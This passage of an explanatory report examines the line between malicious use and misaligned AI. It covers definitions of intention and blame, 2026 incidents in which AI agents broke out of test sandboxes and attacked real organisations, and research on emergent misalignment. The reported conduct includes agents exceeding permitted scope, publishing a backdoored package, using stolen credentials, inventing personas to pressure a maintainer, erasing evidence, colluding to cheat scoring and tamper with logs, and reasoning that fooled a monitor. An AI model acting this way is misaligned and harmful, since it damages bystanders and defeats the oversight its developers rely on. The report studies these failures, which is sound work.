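On this view, the attacker's obedient agent is misaligned because it favours its user over society. Gabriel and Keeling want assistants to be "loyal but not too loyal". The secretly trained agent had no clear place in Shah and colleagues' scheme, but here it is also misaligned, because it favours its developer over both the user and everyone who installs the package. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that developers plausibly owe users the duties that the law imposes on trustees and others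 in positions of trust, which are loyalty, care, good faith and candour. A developer who hid a backdoor habit in an assistant would presumably breach all four.

The broader definition has drawbacks. Somebody has to decide what counts as "disproportionately", and Gabriel and Keeling acknowledge that it is unclear who should do so and on what basis. Reasonable people will disagree about whether a model that helps a penetration tester is too loyal to its user, or one that refuses is too restrictive. The definition also makes "misaligned" much less informative, because it would apply both to an agent that obeyed a thief and to one that attacked a server unprompted, although a developer would need to respond to the two quite differently.

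Much of this disagreement disappears if people say whom a system is aligned with. An attacker's agent is aligned with the attacker but not with society, and usually not with its developer. A chatbot that a criminal has built for other criminals may be aligned with both its developer and its users, which is why it is dangerous. This report uses "misaligned" in a narrower sense, to describe a system that does what neither its developers nor its users intended. An agent that obeys an attacker is therefore malicious but not misaligned.

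### Does the distinction collapse in practice?

In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Ngo (2024) suggested dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. A person uses an AI tool to do something harmful, but can simply tell an AI agent to do it. What happens after that instruction may look the same as if the agent had acted on its own initiative, and Ngo doubts that the instruction is the most important part.

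Ngo, who based the talk on research done at OpenAI, gave some technical parallels. A company needs much the same system to monitor its users for abuse as to monitor its AI for bad behaviour. Detecting a backdoor that somebody planted in a model resembles detecting a model that behaves well until it sees a chance to misbehave, because in both cases certain inputs would radically change what the model does. Stopping one AI from sending another a hidden message that makes it misbehave is similar to stopping a human from jailbreaking a model.

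Ngo also argued that policymakers should care more about how powerful the people and systems involved are. Terrorists who want a biological weapon pose a very different problem from a state that wants one, though both cases are misuse. Likewise, a misaligned AI on one obscure server is very different from one that a major military has deployed widely. Ngo proposed the term "misaligned coalition" for any group of humans and AIs that tries to grab power illegitimately, and argued that outsiders mostly don't need to know whether the humans or the AIs are in charge.

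A program can scan a software library for backdoors without any information about why they are there, but whether somebody told the agent to put them there still matters a great deal for what is likely to happen next. If an attacker did, the attacker may well try again with a different model, while other people's copies of the agent are probably safe. If nobody did, there is no attacker to catch, and any copy that receives a similar task might do the same thing. Shah and colleagues separate misuse from misalignment because the measures that work against bad human actors differ significantly from those that work against bad AI.

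"Misaligned coalition" also leaves out attackers who aren't trying to seize power, such as a thief who wants money or an agent trying to obtain a file, though Ngo's examples include terrorist groups and law-breaking corporations. Ngo offered the talk as a provocation, and the proposal makes most sense for the largest threats.

One system can be both malicious and misaligned, which is a reason to doubt the distinction. Suppose an attacker tells an agent to break into one company, and the agent does it with a software package that also infects thousands of others. The attacker intended to harm the first company but not the rest. Shah and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which a misaligned AI recruits a criminal to help it smuggle out a copy of itself.

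Rob Bensinger, another participant in the discussion of Krueger's post, would firmly class some of these combinations as accidents. Bensinger argued that if someone tries to become a dictator with the help of an AI but can't control it, that person's intentions don't matter, since the result will be much like any other accident. That seems right for a total loss of control, but less convincing for the attacker who got into the intended company and did a lot of extra damage along the way, because the attacker's wishes explain part of the harm and the agent's behaviour explains the rest.

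Byrnes called the line between what an AI's designers intended and what they never wanted "pretty solid". Krueger replied that it is less solid than it looks, because intentions are "perhaps best thought of as incomplete specifications". Byrnes agreed that some cases are unclear but considered them edge cases in debates about AI that might kill everyone.

Cases between malice and misalignment may be less marginal for ordinary agents. A user who types "get me that file, whatever it takes" probably hasn't considered whether this includes breaking into a stranger's server. Saying the user intended the break-in would be misleading, but "whatever it takes" makes it harder to say that the agent went against the user's wishes. Most instructions leave something out, and agents have to fill the gaps. Ordering a break-in is still very different from failing to rule one out, so the distinction holds,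 but some real cases will fall between the two.

### Can a system itself intend harm?

If malice means hatred or spite, there is little reason to attribute it to the agent that tried to get a file. Researchers sometimes give a model a goal and put it under pressure, for instance by threatening to shut it down. Some models have responded with strategic, deceptive or harmful actions. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* points out that these results don't mean that deployed models have malicious objectives.

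Intention implies less about a system than malice does, and computer scientists have tried to define it without assuming that machines have feelings. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, describe an agent by its beliefs about what causes what and by how much it values each possible outcome. Roughly, the agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action been unable to affect that outcome.

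They illustrate this with a man called Louis, who plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus is about to have lunch with Sibella. Rufus stands between Louis and an inheritance. Louis would still plant the bomb if it couldn't hurt Sibella, but not if it couldn't hurt Rufus, so he intends to kill only Rufus.

This simple test fails if Louis wants both Rufus and Sibella dead and either death would be reason enough for the bomb. He would go ahead even if Rufus were safe, and also if Sibella were safe, so the test implies that he intends neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's full definition therefore uses groups of outcomes, specifically the smallest group that, once settled, would leave Louis with no reason to prefer the bomb to the alternatives.

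Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) found in *The Reasons that Agents Act* that the earlier definition of intention can include outcomes an agent can't influence. For example, a video app might score points for the time its user spends watching, and score highest when the user falls asleep with the app running. The earlier definition implies that the app intended the user to fall asleep, though nothing the app did could have caused it. Ward and colleagues' definition requires the agent's choice to make a difference to the outcome, at least according to the agent's picture of the world.

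The basic idea is that an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good had the outcome been guaranteed anyway. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to get the money, because he wouldn't bother with the fire if the money were coming anyway. Destroying the car was a side effect, because he would still want the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. Means to an end also count as intended, so a robot that has to prevent people from switching it off in order to fetch coffee intends to prevent them.

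By this standard, the agent that published a backdoored package to fetch a file probably intended to break into the server. It would not have needed the package if it could have got in another way. It did not intend to infect the several hundred programmers' computers, since those did not help it get the file. An agent can therefore intend something harmful without aiming at harm for its own sake.

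The definition also suggests a test for something closer to malice, which is to give the agent the file and see whether it still publishes the package. If it does, it wasn't publishing the package to get the file, though the cause might be a bug or a habit rather than a desire to cause damage. The secretly trained agent might well fail this test, because its designer taught it to add backdoors whatever the user's task. If it did, both the system and its designer would have a harmful intention.

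Ward and colleagues tried tests of this kind on real systems. One was an agent trained on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of it, the agent kept running to the right, so it had not been going there to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in varied places changed course.

They also tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. A user reported a possible heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues took this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help. In another test, they told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It stopped trying once the user had said the word, but kept going when the user said "apple" instead.

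A further test showed that the method can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive into English, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make" it, naming the explosive. Applied mechanically, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives and stopped because the user already knew. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what it was translating until the user named it, or the new wording may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. A changed answer is evidence of intention only if the model's assessment of the situation is otherwise unchanged.

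These were a few demonstrations on a model that developers have long since surpassed. The method also assumes that a system adapts sensibly to changed circumstances and understands the situation as its testers do. The second assumption may be getting harder to meet because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. A model that recognises a test might change its behaviour for that reason alone.

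### Purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence

The law needs to distinguish people who want to cause harm from people who are merely careless, and it recognises several grades in between. The Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have drawn on for their criminal laws, has four:

- **Purpose:** the person's conscious aim is to cause the result. The attacker who orders a backdoored package in order to get into programmers' computers acts with purpose.
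- **Knowledge:** the person is practically certain that the result will follow, whether or not it is the aim. An attacker might want only one bank's files but know that the package will infect hundreds of other computers.
- **Recklessness:** the person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A developer's engineers might have seen their agent attack outside systems before and connected it to the internet anyway.
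- **Negligence:** the person should have been aware of such a risk but wasn't. The engineers might never have checked whether their test environment had an internet connection.

Ward and colleagues' definition of intent leaves out the second grade, knowledge, on purpose. Bob knew that the fire would destroy Alice's car, but they count only results that the agent wanted, either for their own sake or as a means. Lawyers often treat a near-certain side effect as intended too. Someone who blows up an airliner for the insurance money can still be charged with murder, even if the passengers' deaths were only a side effect. Shah and colleagues' definition of misalignment is closer to the legal idea of knowledge, because it covers any harm that the system knowingly causes against its developer's intent. However, they use "knowingly" broadly enough to include a model with a learned "instinctive" bias.

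"Malicious" fits people who cause harm on purpose, and most people would also apply it to an attacker who knows that bystanders will suffer. "Misaligned" describes the system and leaves open how much its developers are to blame, since they might have been reckless or negligent, or have taken every reasonable precaution. Krueger objected to the word "accident" mainly because it makes a risk that developers should have taken seriously sound like one nobody could have predicted. Byrnes disagreed, pointing out that someone who crashes while driving with closed eyes on a dare has had an accident and is still to blame.

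Another participant suggested using "recklessness" for catastrophic risks from misalignment. Bensinger objected that researchers who don't feel reckless would assume the warning wasn't about them. The word would also draw attention to the developers' state of mind and away from the AI's properties. This is a good reason to use different words for problems with a system and problems with its developers.

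Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner offer a way to put a number on blame that works even when nobody intended the harm. They first calculate how much an action raised the probability of the bad outcome compared with an alternative. They then reduce that figure if the alternative would have cost more:

blame = increase in probability × (N − extra cost of the alternative) ÷ N

N is a number larger than the cost of any available action. The larger N is, the less cost counts as an excuse. The final score is the highest that any alternative gives.

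Suppose a company can test its agent either on the open internet or on an isolated network, which would cost 2 units more, and that N is 10. The company believes that the open test has a 1% chance of leading to an attack on outsiders and that the isolated test has none. Its degree of blame is 0.01 × 0.8, or 0.008. But if the company should have known from published research that the chance was 30%, its degree of blame rises to 0.24.

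Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner argue that when a person's belief was unreasonable, we should use the probability they should have believed instead. Their examples are a driver who has had several beers and thinks an accident unlikely, and a doctor who prescribes a dangerous drug without reading the warnings. This comes close to the legal idea of negligence. The difficulty then becomes deciding what a careful company would have believed. Before any agent had attacked an outsider during a test, even a careful company might have put the chance of such an attack close to zero.

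## What happens when a model attacks real systems and nobody meant it to?

In 2026, AI models attacked real organisations during security tests, although neither their developers nor their testers wanted them to. OpenAI disclosed the first case on 21 July. Some of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets. The programmer Willison (2026) explained that the models were trying to get the solutions to the test they were taking.

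The news prompted Anthropic to search its own records, where it eventually found four incidents involving versions of Claude. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, caught one of the same models attacking strangers during its own tests in late July. Other companies also disclosed incidents that summer. Anthropic's cases are unusually informative about misaligned attacks because its researchers had a step-by-step record of each one and could run the models again.

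### Anthropic's four incidents

All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve secret information, the "flag". The instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had left a connection open. The instructions set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models had their normal safety training but ran without the filters and monitoring that protect the public versions, because the purpose was to measure what they could do.

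The incident that worries Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5. During the exercise, it found a document with instructions for a fictional company's staff to install a software package that didn't exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public site where most Python software comes from. It needed an email address to register, and tried to find money for a phone number so it could get an address, but failed. It eventually found an email provider that PyPI hadn't blocked.

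Fifteen real systems then installed the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that routinely install new packages in isolation to check them for malware. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter that company's live database. The package was online for less than an hour. Anthropic credits PyPI's automated security systems with removing it, but *Edition 14*, a newsletter issue by the journalist Hakan (2026), links to a newspaper story whose headline credits a man from Vienna.

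Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because the company's name was nearly the same as the fictional target's. In four runs, the model failed to find the flag where it was supposed to look, came across the real company's web application and attacked that instead. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In the most aggressive run, it also deleted a user's account. The model acknowledged in its written reasoning that the system was real, but this didn't make it stop in any of the four runs.

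The third model was unreleased and used for research. Its target machine shut down automatically partway through the exercise. While looking for the machine, the model reached the open internet, tested whether it was real, and concluded that it was a replica of the entire internet. The model scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's system. Much later it recognised the company's name, declared the system out of bounds and stopped.

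The fourth incident was the earliest, in January 2026, but Anthropic's first search missed it. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried eight times to give up, but the command for ending the exercise didn't work. It got onto the internet, broke into a stranger's machine, changed settings on it and read one person's private information. Anthropic has studied this case less closely than the other three.

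### How Anthropic changed its diagnosis

On 30 July, Anthropic called the three incidents it then knew about "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model through a test. On this account, the models attacked real systems because they had reason to think the systems were simulated. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own.

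A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identified two alignment failures in addition to the operational one. The full assessment, published in September, calls them "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and "recklessness", in which it keeps trying to finish its task even when this could do harm. Anthropic now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said about them.

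The research model's behaviour had also reassured Anthropic, but a further test weakened that reassurance. When Anthropic restarted the model from the moment it recognised the real company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. It might have stopped later in some of the others, but its original good behaviour seems to have been at least partly luck.

### Did Mythos 5 believe it was in a simulation?

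The July diagnosis depended on the models' sincerity, so Anthropic tested it in four ways, most extensively for Mythos 5.

The first was to read the reasoning that the model wrote between actions. Early on, Mythos 5 ran into PyPI's defences against bots and wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet" and that publishing the package there would be a real attack and not okay. One step later, it concluded that the internet was probably simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. After that, it explained away nearly every sign that the internet was real. For example, it took the security companies' scanners for scripted actors in the exercise.

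Overall, Mythos 5 clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. When Anthropic showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5, they judged 79% of it to be real, so the model could evidently recognise the signs. But the comparison probably exaggerates the bias. The fresh copies didn't see the earlier context, which included the false statement that there was no internet access. They also had to say whether the evidence was real, a question the original model's reasoning often didn't address.

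The second method was to pause the recorded run and ask the model questions. Around the time it committed to publishing the package, Mythos 5 acknowledged in up to 88% of its answers that it might affect real systems. By the time it published, it almost never acknowledged this. It was about twice as likely to admit possible harm (27% versus 13%) when the question described the answer as a private note that its operators wouldn't read. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered the figure to 1–2%. The answers vary with the wording of the question, so Anthropic doesn't treat any one of them as a confession.

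The third method gives the strongest evidence. Anthropic edited what the model had seen and ran it again from that point. Adding signs of a real network just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of runs either way. A single line stating that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, though in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it. A reminder to leave other systems alone stopped it 90% of the time if that was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if it had come three turns earlier.

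Researchers also examined the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it writes, using tools that translate them into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model wrote in its reasoning that the environment was simulated, one of these tools found a signal in the activations that the environment was real. These tools sometimes produce false descriptions, and Anthropic considers this evidence weak.

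If Mythos 5 had attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made the attack less common. It didn't, up to the point where the model was nearly certain that the systems were real. None of this proves that the model knew the truth and lied.

Opus 4.7 had a different problem. It hardly ever raised the question of permission unprompted. When Anthropic paused its run and questioned it, it said in 89% of answers that it was dealing with a real company, and in 75% that it had permission. When asked who had given permission, it answered every time that nobody had. Evidence that the company was real made no difference to its behaviour, but a notice forbidding access cut its rate of engaging with the site from about 69% to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero.

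### Would other models do the same?

Anthropic also built simulations of the situation, in which an automated auditor acts as the model's surroundings. In one, the model could capture the flag only by going outside the permitted scope, and the researchers counted runs in which it did something severely harmful, such as planting a backdoored package or deceiving a person. In another, models got ordinary programming work that they couldn't finish without testing or breaking the boundary of their sandbox, the isolated environment they run in.

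| Claude model | Severe harm in the capture-the-flag exercise | Attempts to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Paganini (2026), in *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*, describes the fall from 82% to 31–33% as real improvement, which it is compared with Mythos 5. But Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did no better than three of the older models in the capture-the-flag exercise, so the first column mostly suggests that Mythos 5 was unusually bad. The second column looks much more like steady progress.

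The percentages don't measure how often these models would attack anyone in ordinary use, because the auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour and nobody knows how often models doing real work face an impossible task and unclear permissions. In every run with severe harm, the model had correctly described its situation as at least partly fake.

AISI's researchers had the same difficulty when they simulated their own incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar but less prominent results in other companies' models. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model says it knows it is in one. That seems right, given how little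 Mythos 5's statements about whether a situation was real affected its actions.

Anthropic found no single cause for the biased reasoning, but it thinks one of its own decisions made Mythos 5 worse. Some early training exercises gave the model an impossible task and rewarded it only for accepting failure. There were weak signs that these exercises made the model lazy, and employees preferred a version trained without them, so Anthropic released that version, a decision it now considers a mistake.

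### The agents that did hide their tracks

Anthropic stresses that in its four incidents Claude worked alone, stuck to its task and never tried to hide what it had done, which AISI and OpenAI could not say about their own incidents.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a security exercise with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off the developers' cyber filters. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project on GitHub and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it.

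When a GitHub user publicly identified the malware, the agent rewrote its code history to remove the evidence, claimed that it had included the code by accident and timed fake endorsements to look independent, according to The Record. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the agent telling a maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair." Another person refused to be rushed, and the project never accepted the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that several cases had come close to causing it. Anthropic's review in October also judged the behaviour severe, according to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026).

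OpenAI's incident was much larger. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at the company on behalf of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, and report their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox, used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July (Greenblatt, 2026). Within four hours they found a general way to cheat on the test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it, and even tried to tamper with logs. The board carried more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). OpenAI didn't know at the time that its agents were hacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

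At least one agent refused to take part after working out that another agent had probably uploaded malicious datasets. A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong drew attention to the agent and asked for its name, so that people could honour it.

### What has METR found about Claude?

As of early December 2026, METR doesn't appear to have published any findings on Anthropic's four incidents. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an investigation of at least eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from beyond the incidents. METR has said a thorough investigation also needs the ability to search a model's training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Anthropic's public description of the agreement doesn't mention giving METR that ability.

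METR's review of part of Anthropic's August risk report is easy to mistake for the same thing. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from that report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it redacted nothing.

For now, the explanation of why Claude broke into those organisations comes almost entirely from the company that makes Claude. It is more credible because the company's findings became less flattering as it investigated further, and because AISI's researchers independently found the same habit of making poor excuses in Mythos 5, although in a different incident.

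### Was any of this malicious?

Some of Anthropic's experiments come close to a direct test for malice, which would be to hand a model the flag and see whether it kept attacking. Anthropic never ran that test itself. When the instructions offered the research model a way to quit without penalty, it quit every time within a few turns of losing its target. The early Opus 4.6 tried to quit eight times without any such offer. Opus 4.7 left the real company alone once the operator told it to. An agent working for a thief would have had reason to continue in all three situations.

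This is good evidence that the models weren't pursuing harm for its own sake, but it doesn't make the harm accidental in every sense. Mythos 5 had no prior information about the security company whose scanner ran its package, but it deliberately used that company's credentials to enter a database, presumably in case this led to the flag. It intended that break-in under the definition of intention used by Ward and colleagues, which includes means to an end. A model that puts the chance of hurting a stranger at 5% and carries on also looks reckless in something like the legal sense, if its answer is meaningful.

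Investigators who find fake accounts and a doctored history can't conclude that a hostile person was in charge. AISI attributes the deception in its incident to the agent's pursuit of the exercise, since nobody had told it to deceive anyone. An agent that needs a maintainer's approval has much the same reason as a criminal to invent supporters and delete evidence.

The absence of concealment is less reassuring than it sounds, too. Anthropic tested one of its after-the-fact monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 transcript, and it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model's repeated statements that everything was simulated had persuaded the monitor, which is itself a language model. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. The biased reasoning misled the monitor about as well as a deliberate cover story could have. (Other safeguards that Anthropic tested, including the filters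 on its public models, would have blocked the attack.)

### Does the victim have any reason to care?

The break-ins did much the same immediate damage as a thief might have. A stranger obtained outsiders' credentials and users' data, and one company lost a user's account. Paganini calls Claude's lack of a wider agenda "cold comfort" for the security company whose database it entered.

After a break-in, a thief may sell the data or demand a ransom, while Anthropic contacted the victims and offered to help them repair the damage. It could also tell them what the model had done, which thieves rarely do. But this help came late. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed anything, although the earliest of those three incidents dated from April. The victim of the January break-in had to wait until at least August for help.

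The difference also affects who should expect an attack. Even a small firm that wouldn't interest a criminal may be at risk, since Claude's victims needed only to have the wrong name, a nearby network address or a scanner that installed new packages. The defences are mostly the same ones that work against people. Anthropic says that its models got in by basic means such as weak passwords, and the GitHub maintainer rejected the malicious code without needing to know who had written it.

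Unintended attacks matter in practice mainly because the same mistake can happen again without anybody deciding to repeat it. Four runs of Opus 4.7 attacked the same company because they were all given the same faulty exercise. Inside the company's system, the model found user accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left there. Since there was no criminal to catch, stopping the attacks required somebody to find the exercise and turn it off.

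## Does training a model to do one harmful thing make it harmful in general?

Sometimes it does. In February 2025, researchers reported that a model they had trained to write insecure code had started praising Nazis and recommending murder in conversations unrelated to code. They called this **emergent misalignment**, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow harmful task. If such training is enough to make a model dangerous, someone could do it on purpose with little effort, and a careless company could do it by accident.

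### The insecure-code experiment

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on examples of a particular task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the *Nature* version of their study, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples. In each, a user asks for help with a simple programming task, and the assistant replies with code that contains a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw.

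As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks. The researchers also asked it eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A separate copy of GPT-4o scored the answers for harm, and the researchers discarded any that made no sense. About 20% of the answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. In one answer, the model declared that AI should enslave humans. In another, it told a user who was tired of her husband to consider hiring a hitman.

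The 20% figure depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that Betley and colleagues picked those eight questions because they produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%. The 20% figure also depends on the model, and rose to about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1.

### Three controls

The researchers trained other copies of the model on slightly different data to find out what was causing this.

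One set of models was fine-tuned on **secure code** written in response to the same requests. These models gave almost no misaligned answers, so fine-tuning alone, even on code, didn't cause the misalignment.

Another set of models learned to comply with harmful requests, as a jailbroken model does, but didn't show the same broad misalignment when people asked innocent questions. Emergent misalignment is different from this loss of safeguards, because the insecure-code models still refused most openly harmful requests but sometimes gave dangerous advice to people who hadn't asked for anything harmful.

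Another control used the same insecure code in the assistant's replies as the main experiment, but the user explicitly asked for security flaws and gave a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. Models trained on this data also gave practically no misaligned answers.

This last group was trained on the same flawed code as the original one but did not turn out as badly, so the code alone does not seem to explain the harm. Only the request differed, and it changed what the code implied about the assistant. An assistant that gives flawed code to a teacher who asks for it is being helpful, while one that slips the same code to a beginner is harming the person it is supposed to help. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the apparent intention behind the replies matters, as well as their content.

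In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans explained how training a model to write flawed code could make it harmful in general. A malicious assistant would be more likely than a well-meaning one to give a beginner flawed code. Training makes the model more likely to produce such code, and it can do this by making the assistant slightly more malicious at every step. Being malicious only about code would be enough to fit the examples, but they all show bad behaviour, so nothing in the training pushes the assistant to stay well-behaved elsewhere.

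In a later experiment, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026, *Conditional misalignment*) trained GPT-4.1 on the same teaching examples, then worded the test questions like requests from a teacher. This wording raised the misalignment rate from near zero to 7.1%. With the same wording, models trained on secure code stayed near zero, and GPT-4o trained on the teaching examples reached only 0.3%. Including an innocent reason in the training data still seems to prevent most of the misalignment, but in GPT-4.1 it also confined some of the misalignment to conversations that resemble the training.

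### What the referees doubted

In *Nature*'s *Peer Review File*, one referee called the teaching control "a striking result" and recommended publication. The referee also wondered whether emergent misalignment might already have happened outside the laboratory, in the "MechaHitler" incidents involving xAI's chatbot Grok.

Referee 2 still had substantial reservations after a revision, mainly that the result shouldn't have surprised anyone. Earlier work had found that a single pattern in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses requests, so training that disrupts this pattern in one subject could easily disrupt it in all of them. The authors replied that refusal concerns how a model responds to harmful requests, whereas their model harmed users who hadn't made any. The jailbreak control supports this reply. However, *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs* (Mushtaq,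 Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) has since linked the effect to unlearning, which is training meant to remove something from a model, a connection the referee had also asked about.

The referee also thought the authors were treating the model too much like a person. The referee suggested that the model might have no notion of deception, and that the mention of a class might simply be a strong cue that kept the effects of the training from spreading. The authors answered with other groups' work, including an OpenAI study that found a "toxic persona" feature inside misaligned models. This work is evidence about what happens inside the models, but it doesn't rule out the referee's explanation of the teaching control. The 7.1% that Dubiński and colleagues later found is roughly what we would expect if the referee were right, since the misalignment returned with the cue.

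Referee 2 also objected to the word "emergent", because scientists who study complex systems use it differently. The authors first replied that too many papers already used the term for them to change it. They later added that AI researchers call an ability emergent if large models have it and small ones don't. That definition fits the effect of training on insecure code better than the effect of training on other data, since bad advice has produced the effect in models with only half a billion parameters.

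The referee's remaining complaints were that misalignment was rare in models other than GPT-4o, at around 3% or less on the questions chosen in advance, and that the paper tested no defences. The authors replied that the rates were higher in GPT-4.1 and that other researchers had tried defences. They conceded that developers who choose their training data carefully are unlikely to run into the problem.

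### How reliable is the effect?

Many groups have reproduced the effect, often with stronger results. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless tips for extreme sports has produced misalignment rates of up to 40%. Betley and colleagues produced it with number sequences. They instructed a model to be evil, had it continue the sequences, and then trained GPT-4o on the results, which were full of numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The effect was strongest when the test questions had the same format as the training data.

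The effect isn't universal, though. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, twice each. Only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became more misaligned both times than the same models trained on secure code. Bad medical advice affected all 12, perhaps because questions about harm and safety are much closer to medicine than to programming. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that superficial features of the data can mislead researchers. A few good examples appeared to cure misaligned models almost at once, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length.

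Researchers also disagree about whether developers can avoid the problem by stopping training early. Betley and colleagues doubted it, because in the model they tracked, misalignment and skill at the task grew together for much of the training. Schreiber and Goldstein found that their models had learned 93% of the task on average before any statistically significant misalignment appeared. But a difference too small to be statistically significant can still be real, and when Schreiber and Goldstein used prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, one of their two most affected models did about as badly after stopping early as after full training. When the task was medical advice, stopping early prevented misalignment only if the model also missed more than a tenth of what it was supposed to learn.

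### Why would it spread?

Training adjusts a model to reduce its errors on the examples, and usually many different adjustments would work. A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine, or to give bad advice in general. Soligo, Turner, Rajamanoharan and Nanda compared these two solutions in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (ICLR 2026). They found that the model becomes broadly bad because the general solution is easier to learn. According to the summary of their findings in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), that solution fits the examples with less error, is more stable, and has more influence on the model's predictions for the kind of text it originally learned from.

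Soligo and colleagues also argue that models trained on different harmful data end up with much the same "misalignment direction", a pattern in their activations that researchers can add to make a model behave worse or remove to make it behave better. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) offers some support for this. Removing a small set of parameters associated with one harmful subject often reduced the misalignment that came from training on another.

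Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that every case shares one direction. They scored the directions' similarity on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. In one model, the directions for bad medical advice and risky financial advice scored 0.77, but those for medical advice and insecure code scored −0.04. They then took a model trained on bad medical advice and removed its own misalignment direction, which cut its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. When they instead removed the insecure-code version's direction from the medical-advice model, the rate rose to 15.3%.

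Their explanation is that the harm spreads to whatever the model already represents as similar to the training data. Before any harmful training, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the training examples in the model's activations. Closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Models that were only instructed to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. Rewriting the training data from advice into code, or the reverse, roughly halved the effect without changing the content. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found that a model's activations before the training could predict how it would score afterwards.

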